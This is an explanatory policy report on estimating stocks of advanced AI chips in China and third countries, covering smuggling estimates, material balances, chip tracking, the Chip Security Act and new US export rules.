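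Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number approved for both companies' products. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, including licensed ones. Treating the approvals as deliveries would have overestimated the addition to Chinese stocks several times over.

### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad

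A sale leaves a license file only if the seller believes it needs a license. In November 2023 BIS began to require a license for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever the chips were delivered. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made this requirement part of a new worldwide one for the most powerful chips. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, the announcement led some exporters to wonder whether the old requirement had lapsed too.

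The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 license requirement had applied all along. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) covers, for example, a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which BIS updated on 17 June, confirms that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

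The license files therefore have a gap of about a year, because a seller that thought the requirement had lapsed would not have applied for a license to sell to that Malaysian company. If the servers came directly from Taiwan, there was no American export declaration either. BIS also told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, so chips bought during that year could stay in service.

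Critics say the purchases were large. Tom's Hardware says the guidance closes a loophole and cites a South China Morning Post estimate in the "hundreds of thousands". That estimate comes from one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence whether it counts chips or servers. The headline refers to chips, but the text can be read as referring to servers, which often hold eight chips each.

BIS says there was no loophole, because the license requirement had been in force since 2023. Nvidia says a letter already required it to seek licenses. Critics could still be right that chips were sold to Chinese subsidiaries without licenses. If BIS is right about the law, any such sales were violations rather than lawful stockpiling, but the chips reached the same data centers. Nvidia's letter doesn't rule out such sales either, because it did not bind the server makers and distributors that resell many of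 Nvidia's chips.

BIS could narrow the dispute by counting license applications for Chinese-owned companies outside China in three periods: from November 2023 to May 2025, during the following year, when the rules were in doubt, and after the May 2026 guidance. A drop in the second period would suggest that sellers had changed their reading of the rules. Low numbers throughout would be harder to interpret, because BIS presumes denial for these buyers and many sellers would not bother to apply. A rise after the guidance might reflect only its clearer instructions. The guidance also points companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, and these disclosures could supply dates and quantities for some of the missing sales. The reports required by the November 2026 rule could do the same for later activity. Neither the disclosures nor the reports would normally become public.

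## Counting chips from factory to data center

A chip sold without a license has no license file, but a factory made it, and it is still in a building somewhere unless someone has scrapped it. Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning to look for missing uranium and plutonium. Their method, the material balance, compares recorded stock and flows with a physical count to find any difference. For AI hardware, this method can help estimate how many chips are missing, but it can seldom identify who has them.

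### The material balance

The calculation has four terms:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − counted closing stock

A data center's receipts are the chips delivered to it, and its shipments include any it has sold, returned or scrapped. A country's receipts are its domestic production plus imports.

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed illustrates the method on a small scale. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, and that Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A new company has no opening stock, so if Megaspeed sold none of the chips, about 50,000 are unexplained. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in a warehouse or in transit during the count. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia "counted every one", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing,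 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Over a whole country or industry, most of the terms are estimates. Suppose analysts estimate that factories made one million chips, and inspectors estimate that 950,000 are in data centers. There was no opening stock and nobody recorded any exports, so 50,000 chips are unexplained. Suppose also that each figure has a standard error, or typical error, of 5 percent. That is 50,000 chips for production and 47,500 for the count. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

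√(50,000² + 47,500²) ≈ 69,000

The unexplained difference is smaller than its standard error, so it does not show that any chips are missing. The 95 percent range runs from 185,000 chips missing to 85,000 more chips counted than the factories are thought to have made.

Analysts often treat a difference as meaningful once it exceeds two standard errors. In this example, that threshold depends on the accuracy of the two figures as follows:

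| Error in each figure | Standard error of the difference | Smallest meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69,000 chips | 138,000 chips |
| 2% | 28,000 chips | 55,000 chips |
| 1% | 14,000 chips | 28,000 chips |
| 0.5% | 7,000 chips | 14,000 chips |

Even these thresholds are optimistic, because if exactly 138,000 chips were missing and both figures had 5 percent errors, the calculated difference would fall short of the threshold about half the time.

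Nuclear inspectors also have to work with uncertain totals. A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by up to 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors inside a building can count them exactly, and most of the error comes from factories and buildings they can't enter.

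The formula for the standard error also leaves out bookkeeping mistakes. On 15 April 2026, the research group Epoch AI corrected its estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. It had counted the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from a category called "Other". This inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100), or 5 percent. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China.

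### Estimating output from a few suppliers

Production is the easier side of the balance to estimate, because so few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the supply chain as part of a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

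Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

An analyst can start by estimating chip output from packaging. If a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 16 large chips, and 90 percent of the chips work, the plant produces 144,000 working chips a month. Memory deliveries provide a separate check. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the plant must have used 1.28 million stacks that month, including those lost in failed chips. If the memory makers delivered only 1.12 million, that was enough to package 140,000 chips, of which 126,000 would work.

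The two results differ by 18,000 chips. The analyst may have overestimated the plant's capacity, or the plant may have used memory it already had in storage. Stored memory matters before an export control takes effect because a stockpile of parts lets production continue after deliveries stop. Companies also keep their yields (the share of chips that work) secret, so outsiders often have to guess them.

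### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei stockpiled parts as well as finished chips. CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A die is a single piece of processed silicon before packaging. Huawei wasn't allowed to buy these dies, and intermediaries ordered them on its behalf. Huawei could pair the dies with the year's supply of HBM it had bought before the December 2024 control.

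Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies with eight stacks of memory, so the number it can make depends on the scarcer part:

finished chips = share that survive packaging × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Two million dies are enough for at most a million 910Cs, which fits IFP's expectation that Huawei would run short of parts after making about that many. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of the chips survived packaging at the time. The table uses that rate and three hypothetical figures for memory stocks.

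| Dies | Memory stacks | Packaging attempts | Finished chips | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6 million | 750,000 | 562,500 | 500,000 dies |
| 2 million | 8 million | 1 million | 750,000 | Nothing |
| 2 million | 10 million | 1 million | 750,000 | 2 million stacks |

In the first row, Huawei can't use a quarter of the dies until it gets more memory. In the last row, the extra two million memory stacks don't allow it to make any more chips. An analyst who counted only dies, or only memory, would overestimate how many chips the stockpile could produce.

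The number of stacks in a "year's supply" also depends on the rate of production. If Huawei planned to make 500,000 910Cs in a year, it would need about 5.3 million stacks at a 75 percent survival rate. If it then doubled production, the same stock would last six months.

Later estimates suggest that Huawei has used most of the dies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI data, puts China's purchases at roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies. If a quarter of all dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million, more than the minimum that CSIS reported.

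The research firm SemiAnalysis has put TSMC's deliveries higher, at about 2.9 million dies. That would leave roughly 400,000 dies, enough for 150,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC also makes Ascend dies, so more of the TSMC stock may remain than that. Because SMIC adds to the die supply and Chinese memory makers have been slower to replace the foreign HBM, memory is more likely than dies to limit Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks in all, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

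### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Smuggled chips make the balance for China especially uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

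The estimate combines two separate calculations. The first counts chips that left lawful supply chains. Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and investigative journalism, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of the total. Prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips, mostly newer models, add 111,000 H100-equivalents.

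Epoch AI then reduced the total, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe more than half of the total arrived. Finally, Epoch AI scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases make up about 25 percent of all smuggling.

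That last step matters most. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 188,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The second calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed a vendor usually sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Nvidia could not sell the H20. It then scaled up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, since vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade.

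Each calculation used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the assumed ranges many times and records the spread of results. The first gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities.

The detection rate is the weakest number. Epoch AI based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch roughly a quarter to a third of cases, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch. The documentation is also inconsistent, giving a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for the rate in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

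The two calculations are not fully independent, because some chips that reporters saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro. Averaging the two simulations narrows the final range, but overlapping evidence justifies less narrowing than independent evidence would.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI based its vendor calculation on the same CNAS work. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would affect all three. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another indictment could change these numbers considerably.

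Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't show whether smugglers rushed to move chips before a control took effect. For 2024, Epoch divided its yearly total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise from 18 percent of the year's smuggling in the first quarter to 33 percent in the last therefore comes from the production schedule, not records of when chips crossed the border. For 2025, Epoch set higher limits for the months after the H20 requirement took effect, so the figures for those months partly reflect its assumption that the requirement encouraged smuggling.

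### A rough balance for China

ChinaTalk's figures supply the receipts for a national balance:

| Source of chips in China | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total | About 1.8 million | |

Hardly anyone outside China can count the closing stock. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which leaves 200,000 in the balance unexplained. If it counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals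 800,000 H100s, and a million are unexplained.

The first reading is more likely, because Chinese statistics usually use 16-bit speeds. But the estimate for smuggling alone has a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, so neither result is evidence of hidden chips. A government using this method on China would first need to narrow the smuggling estimate.

### Serial numbers and random audits

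A registry would replace many of these estimates with records. Each chip would have a unique number, and owners would report when they received it, where they installed it and to whom they sold it. Belfield proposes building such a system in phases, starting with unique numbers and a registry and moving to a chain of custody with random audits. Gigabyte traced a rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, which shows that serial numbers can already link a chip to its first buyer. But the records belong to the companies, and governments usually see them only after something has gone wrong.

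Importing countries want this information too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, as the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET reports in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share p of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n chips picked at random, their chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

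1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample size needed is almost the same whether the site has 50,000 chips or 500,000. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000. The method works only if the operator doesn't know the sample in advance, because it could otherwise borrow the right chips from another site.

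A registry could also measure stockpiling directly if it recorded both the day each chip arrived and the day it first ran. A buyer that received 20,000 chips in October and had run none of them by March would have a large idle stock, whatever the reason.

### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its responses. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

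Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a test computer in Singapore. If it is there, it could reply to the computer in as little as 3 milliseconds, although real networks are slower. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai. A slow reply doesn't rule out either city, because a busy network or a long cable route can delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur too.

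Someone who controls the chip can lengthen the delay but can't shorten it, so the method is hard to cheat without the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the key as the main danger. A smuggler who extracted it could move the chip to Shanghai and leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in its place.

The test has a more basic weakness for tracking stockpiles, because a chip in a crate has no power and can't respond. A broken chip, or a smuggled one that its new owner keeps off the internet, doesn't respond either. A missing response can prompt an inspection, which is still needed to tell these cases apart.

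### The Chip Security Act

As of 4 December 2026, American law did not yet require either kind of check, but was close to doing so. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill.

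Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the measure in the final text of the defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that the measure had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

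The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, but it leaves the choice of method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster says the company never put anything in writing.

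Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee approved, which gave the department a year after enactment to impose the first requirement and mentioned "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that such inspections would let owners move chips before inspectors arrive. This version would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about predictable inspections follows from the sampling arithmetic. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, estimates that this version would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031, a small sum for a worldwide inspection program.

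The one-year deadline would create its own control window. If the president signs the act in December 2026 with that deadline intact, sellers could export chips without a tracking mechanism until as late as December 2027. A buyer that planned to divert chips would have good reason to order before then. The committee's text would cover older chips when an owner reexports them or sells them within a foreign country, but a smuggler would not report such a sale.

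### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Although the law did not yet require it, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia also said that it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

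Nvidia had earlier applied a narrower rule in Southeast Asia. Cloud providers there had to join the program to become official partners, according to Bloomberg reporting that Tom's Hardware summarizes. Participation was otherwise voluntary. The software, which customers install themselves, estimates a chip's location from network delays and data from the hardware.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement will raise that number, but it applies only to neoclouds. It doesn't cover a manufacturer or bank that buys its own servers, or a shell company that orders servers to resell them. The requirement also depends on a contract with the seller. Nvidia can refuse to supply more chips to a customer that stops reporting, but a customer that has finished stockpiling may not need more.

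### Declaring stocks before a freeze

Governments may agree to limit AI hardware jointly instead of restricting each other's purchases. In a negotiated freeze, countries might promise not to add chips, or not to use them for training above a certain size. Either promise would require an initial count of chips. Each country would declare the chips it held on a cut-off date, inspectors would check the declaration, and all later counts would build on it.

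Both kinds of false declaration can pay. Suppose a country really has one million chips:

| Declaration | What the country could gain | How inspectors could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 | 50,000 chips that nobody monitors | Production and sales records, informants, searches for hidden sites |
| 1,050,000 | A higher limit, if limits depend on opening stocks, or room to add 50,000 chips later | Counting the chips at declared sites |

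Over-declaring is easier to catch than under-declaring, because the country must show inspectors chips that don't exist. If it under-declares, the sites inspectors visit will match its declaration. Inspectors would have to find the missing 50,000 chips by comparing the declared stock with a total based on production records, and with errors of 5 percent they could not distinguish hidden chips from ordinary mistakes.

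Companies that hold smuggled chips would have a further reason to hide them, because they can't declare them without admitting how they got them. An amnesty for declared chips would make honest declarations more likely, but smugglers who expected one would have more reason to buy beforehand. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers, and that some may stockpile chips before a prohibition to keep an unmonitored reserve.

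Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how much an opening declaration could miss. Using Epoch AI data, they attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to known companies. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. ChinaTalk gives the same Epoch AI total in H100-equivalents, so these figures probably measure computing power rather than the number of individual chips.

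Searching for data centers works only for large sites. A facility running 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. In one test the study cites, software found every data center above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Even a very large warehouse of idle chips could look ordinary from above, because it needs almost no power or cooling.

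### How the proposals have changed since 2024

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described two ways to track declared chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which could begin immediately if governments agreed to the access. Alternatively, new chips could report their own location, which would be less intrusive but would first require better protection against tampering. They recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

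Researchers writing in 2026 mostly accept that recommendation but are less confident about chips that already exist. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than hardware already sold and distributed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the regulated clusters get smaller. They review a 2025 treaty proposal, also led by Scher, that would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find.

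Chips with built-in monitoring are also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. It cites an estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in early 2027, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and early 2035. A freeze before then would depend on inspectors, cameras and paper records.

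Ansari also argues that the hardware can be vulnerable to break-ins as long as they leave traces that inspectors can see. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals. This standard would suit stored chips well because a sealed crate needs no electricity or new technology.

### The baseline year in the Montreal Protocol

A freeze based on opening stocks can encourage a rush to buy beforehand, just as a quota based on past purchases can. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this for its first limits by using an earlier year as the baseline. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and from 1989 it limited industrial countries' consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to their 1986 level. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, a calculation much like a material balance.

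Governments chose differently for a later group of chemicals, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). In 2007 they agreed to base developing countries' limits on average consumption in two future years, 2009 and 2010. Each extra tonne consumed in either year raised the limit by half a tonne. Consumption kept rising until then, but demand for air conditioning was also growing quickly, so the rise doesn't prove that countries were consuming more to raise their limits.

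Using a past year has drawbacks. New members had to report their 1986 figures within three months of joining, and the treaty accepted best estimates where records were missing. It also let a country add the output of factories under construction to its 1986 level if it had contracted for them before the signing date and provided for them in national law before 1987. Data center builders would ask for similar treatment, and a rule like the second condition would make it possible to grant this without rewarding projects invented during the talks.

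The comparison with CFCs is limited because the Montreal Protocol capped a yearly flow of chemicals, whereas a chip bought in a rush can run for years. A cut-off date earlier than the start of the talks would keep chips bought during them out of a country's allowance, but the chips would still exist. Negotiators would have to decide whether owners must export these chips, destroy them or leave them switched off under seal, and inspectors would need purchase dates and serial numbers to identify them.

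## Shipments to allied and third countries, and rented computing power

A jump in AI server shipments to a friendly country shortly before a control takes effect has at least three possible explanations. A company may be building a data center it planned long before anyone mentioned a control. It may be lawfully importing equipment early because a cap is coming. Or a trader may be routing the servers through the country to China. The import declaration can be identical in all three cases, so an analyst needs records from the site and the companies behind it.

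| Record | Ordinary construction | Lawful shipment ahead of a cap | First leg of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | Contracted early and enough for the chips | Sometimes connected months after the chips arrive | None, or far too little |
| Installed equipment | Servers running soon after delivery | Crates at the declared site, installed later | Serial numbers missing or found elsewhere |
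| Customer list | Tenants with signed leases | Few tenants at first | No plausible customers |
| Ownership | Usually an established operator | Usually an established operator | Often a new company with obscure owners or lenders |

The quickest way to check whether imported chips are in use is to compare their number with the site's power draw. If a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, imports 20,000 H100s but its site draws only 5 megawatts, at most about 5,000 can be running, because each needs roughly 1 to 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The other 15,000 may be waiting for a grid connection, or they may have left the country.

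Seeing the installed servers is better evidence, but it only shows where they are on the day of the visit. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them. An inspector who visited such a tenant before the chips were re-exported would find a real address, a real power supply and nothing wrong.

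Chips can also stay where they are while a Chinese developer uses them over the internet. The power bills and serial numbers then look the same as for ordinary data center construction, and only the customer list shows that the developer is using the chips.

Ownership records can help identify customers when no customer list is available, but shareholdings may not be enough. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites filings with Malaysia's company register that name Singapore's Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company. These filings alone would have shown only Southeast Asian companies. But Singapore filings reviewed by Reuters show that a subsidiary of Alibaba helped finance Speedmatrix, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix operated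 Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf. The loan was a reason to ask who used the chips, though it doesn't prove who did, and Megaspeed denies illegally diverting any to China.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have counted chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made lawful early shipments to third countries especially attractive. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, from its caps and kept the existing restrictions on countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries each got a default cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027.

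BIS would have subtracted the TPP of each licensed shipment from the destination's allowance and refused further applications once the allowance was used up. An order for 10,000 H100s, at 158 million TPP, would have used a fifth of the allowance. A country could have doubled its allowance by reaching a security agreement with the United States.

Each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these imports didn't count toward the country's cap. Thirty companies that each used this exception in full could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year cap, and an official who tracked only licensed imports would have missed all of them.

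Large companies could avoid the country cap by obtaining "validated end user" status, which came with security and reporting duties. The national version allowed a company up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 in each country where BIS approved it. The universal version was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. A company with this status could place no more than 7 percent of all the AI computing power it owned in any one capped country, and no more than 25 percent outside the allied group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

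Chips shipped before the rule applied would not count toward a country's fixed cap, but they would count toward a company's percentage limit. If a Malaysian company imported 10,000 H100s before the rule applied, it would need no license and the country's allowance would stay intact. If an American company with 500,000 H100s wanted universal status, its limit in Malaysia would be 7 percent of its total, or 35,000. If it shipped 45,000 there before the deadline, it would be over the limit until it had about 643,000 worldwide.

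### Nvidia and Oracle before 15 May 2025

*Nvidia, Oracle Race to Get AI Chips Out of U.S.*, an article in The Information, reported that the American cloud company Oracle was hurrying equipment abroad and had asked some suppliers to ship incomplete products out of the United States for assembly overseas. Nvidia had spent several months urging customers in Asia to order advanced chips as soon as possible.

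The account of Oracle comes from one person with direct knowledge, and the account of Nvidia comes from two people at its distributors. The article's opening gives no quantities. Oracle's request is the stronger sign of a rush, because Nvidia's sales staff have reason to urge early orders in any year, while companies rarely ship half-built servers unless a date matters more to them than the extra cost.

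Shipping unfinished equipment might not have avoided the rule, because American controls still apply to many goods after they leave the United States. Moving a server from an assembler in one country to a data center in another after 15 May could have required a license, so the plan was safest if the server was assembled in the country where Oracle wanted it. Unfinished goods are also harder to track in trade statistics, because customs may record them as computer parts bound for the assembler's country rather than as servers bound for the data center.

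Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the reversal to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The equipment that companies had rushed abroad to avoid the caps stayed there, and the caps never applied. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose sharply that spring, but the monthly total doesn't separate Oracle's purchases from anyone else's.

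### What triggers the remote-access rule

The Diffusion Rule mostly counted chips by destination, but the November 2026 rule also takes into account who can use them. Anyone who supplies advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a license if they know the hardware is going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. This applies worldwide, including in allied countries. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the D:5 countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia.

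The threshold of about 750 H100s is low for a company training large models. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a license in a single low-volume order. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Three to five racks like the one Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia would be enough, depending on the version of the chip.

Several sites count as one if they are "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s in Johor to a developer from Hangzhou, and 300 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam to the developer's Singapore subsidiary:

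| Site | Chips rented | TPP, at 15,800 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 500 | 7.9 million |
| Batam | 300 | 4.74 million |
| Both | 800 | 12.64 million |

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by about 5 percent if the operator networks them so that jobs can move between them. A supplier that knows this needs a license to send more covered chips to either site. If the operator rented out 50 fewer chips, the total would fall below the threshold.

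The result is less clear if the customer in Batam is an unrelated Chinese company. Katten advises data centers to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group, and counting that way would put both customers below the threshold. WilmerHale describes counting the access that companies covered by the rule receive, which reads more like a combined total. BIS would need to clarify which method applies before an operator with many small Chinese customers could be sure whether it exceeds the threshold.

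TPP measures speed rather than hours of use. On its face, the rule therefore covers a customer that rents 800 H100s for a day but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second gets more than 300 times as much computing. A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them, unless its own network made the sites "linked". Officials could not detect this from any single operator's access logs, so they would have to compare customer lists.

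The Vanguard USA cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had earlier told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 percent of new business. That is just below the 50 percent that BIS mentions in its reading of the 2023 control. A provider that stays under this cap can still exceed the new threshold, since 49 percent of a cluster of 10,000 H100s is 4,900 chips, more than six times the limit.

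### Customer checks and later changes of use

A supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not provide this information, the regulations presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight says suppliers may have to look past the direct customer, because the rule also covers computing power rented to, for example, a Singapore company that trains models for a Chinese one.

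The duty to get a license continues after delivery. Suppose a data center operator in Bangkok buys 2,000 H100s for a Thai bank, which cancels its contract a year later. The operator must get a license before renting the chips to a Chinese developer, even though the servers have not moved and the operator may not have imported them itself. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients of this requirement in advance. Neither customs records nor a location check would reveal the change of customer.

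The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption, because it lets operators continue serving recommendation systems for only 90 days before they need a license. The end-use control also excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own restrictions.

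Another part of the rule tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. These checks could limit stockpiling through intermediaries, such as Huawei's purchases of TSMC dies. They also affect friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

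### Licenses and monthly reports

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Licenses were previously required for about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries with new requirements, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Other law firms name only the five countries, probably because the Emirates were already in a country group subject to licensing, whose requirements the rule restores.

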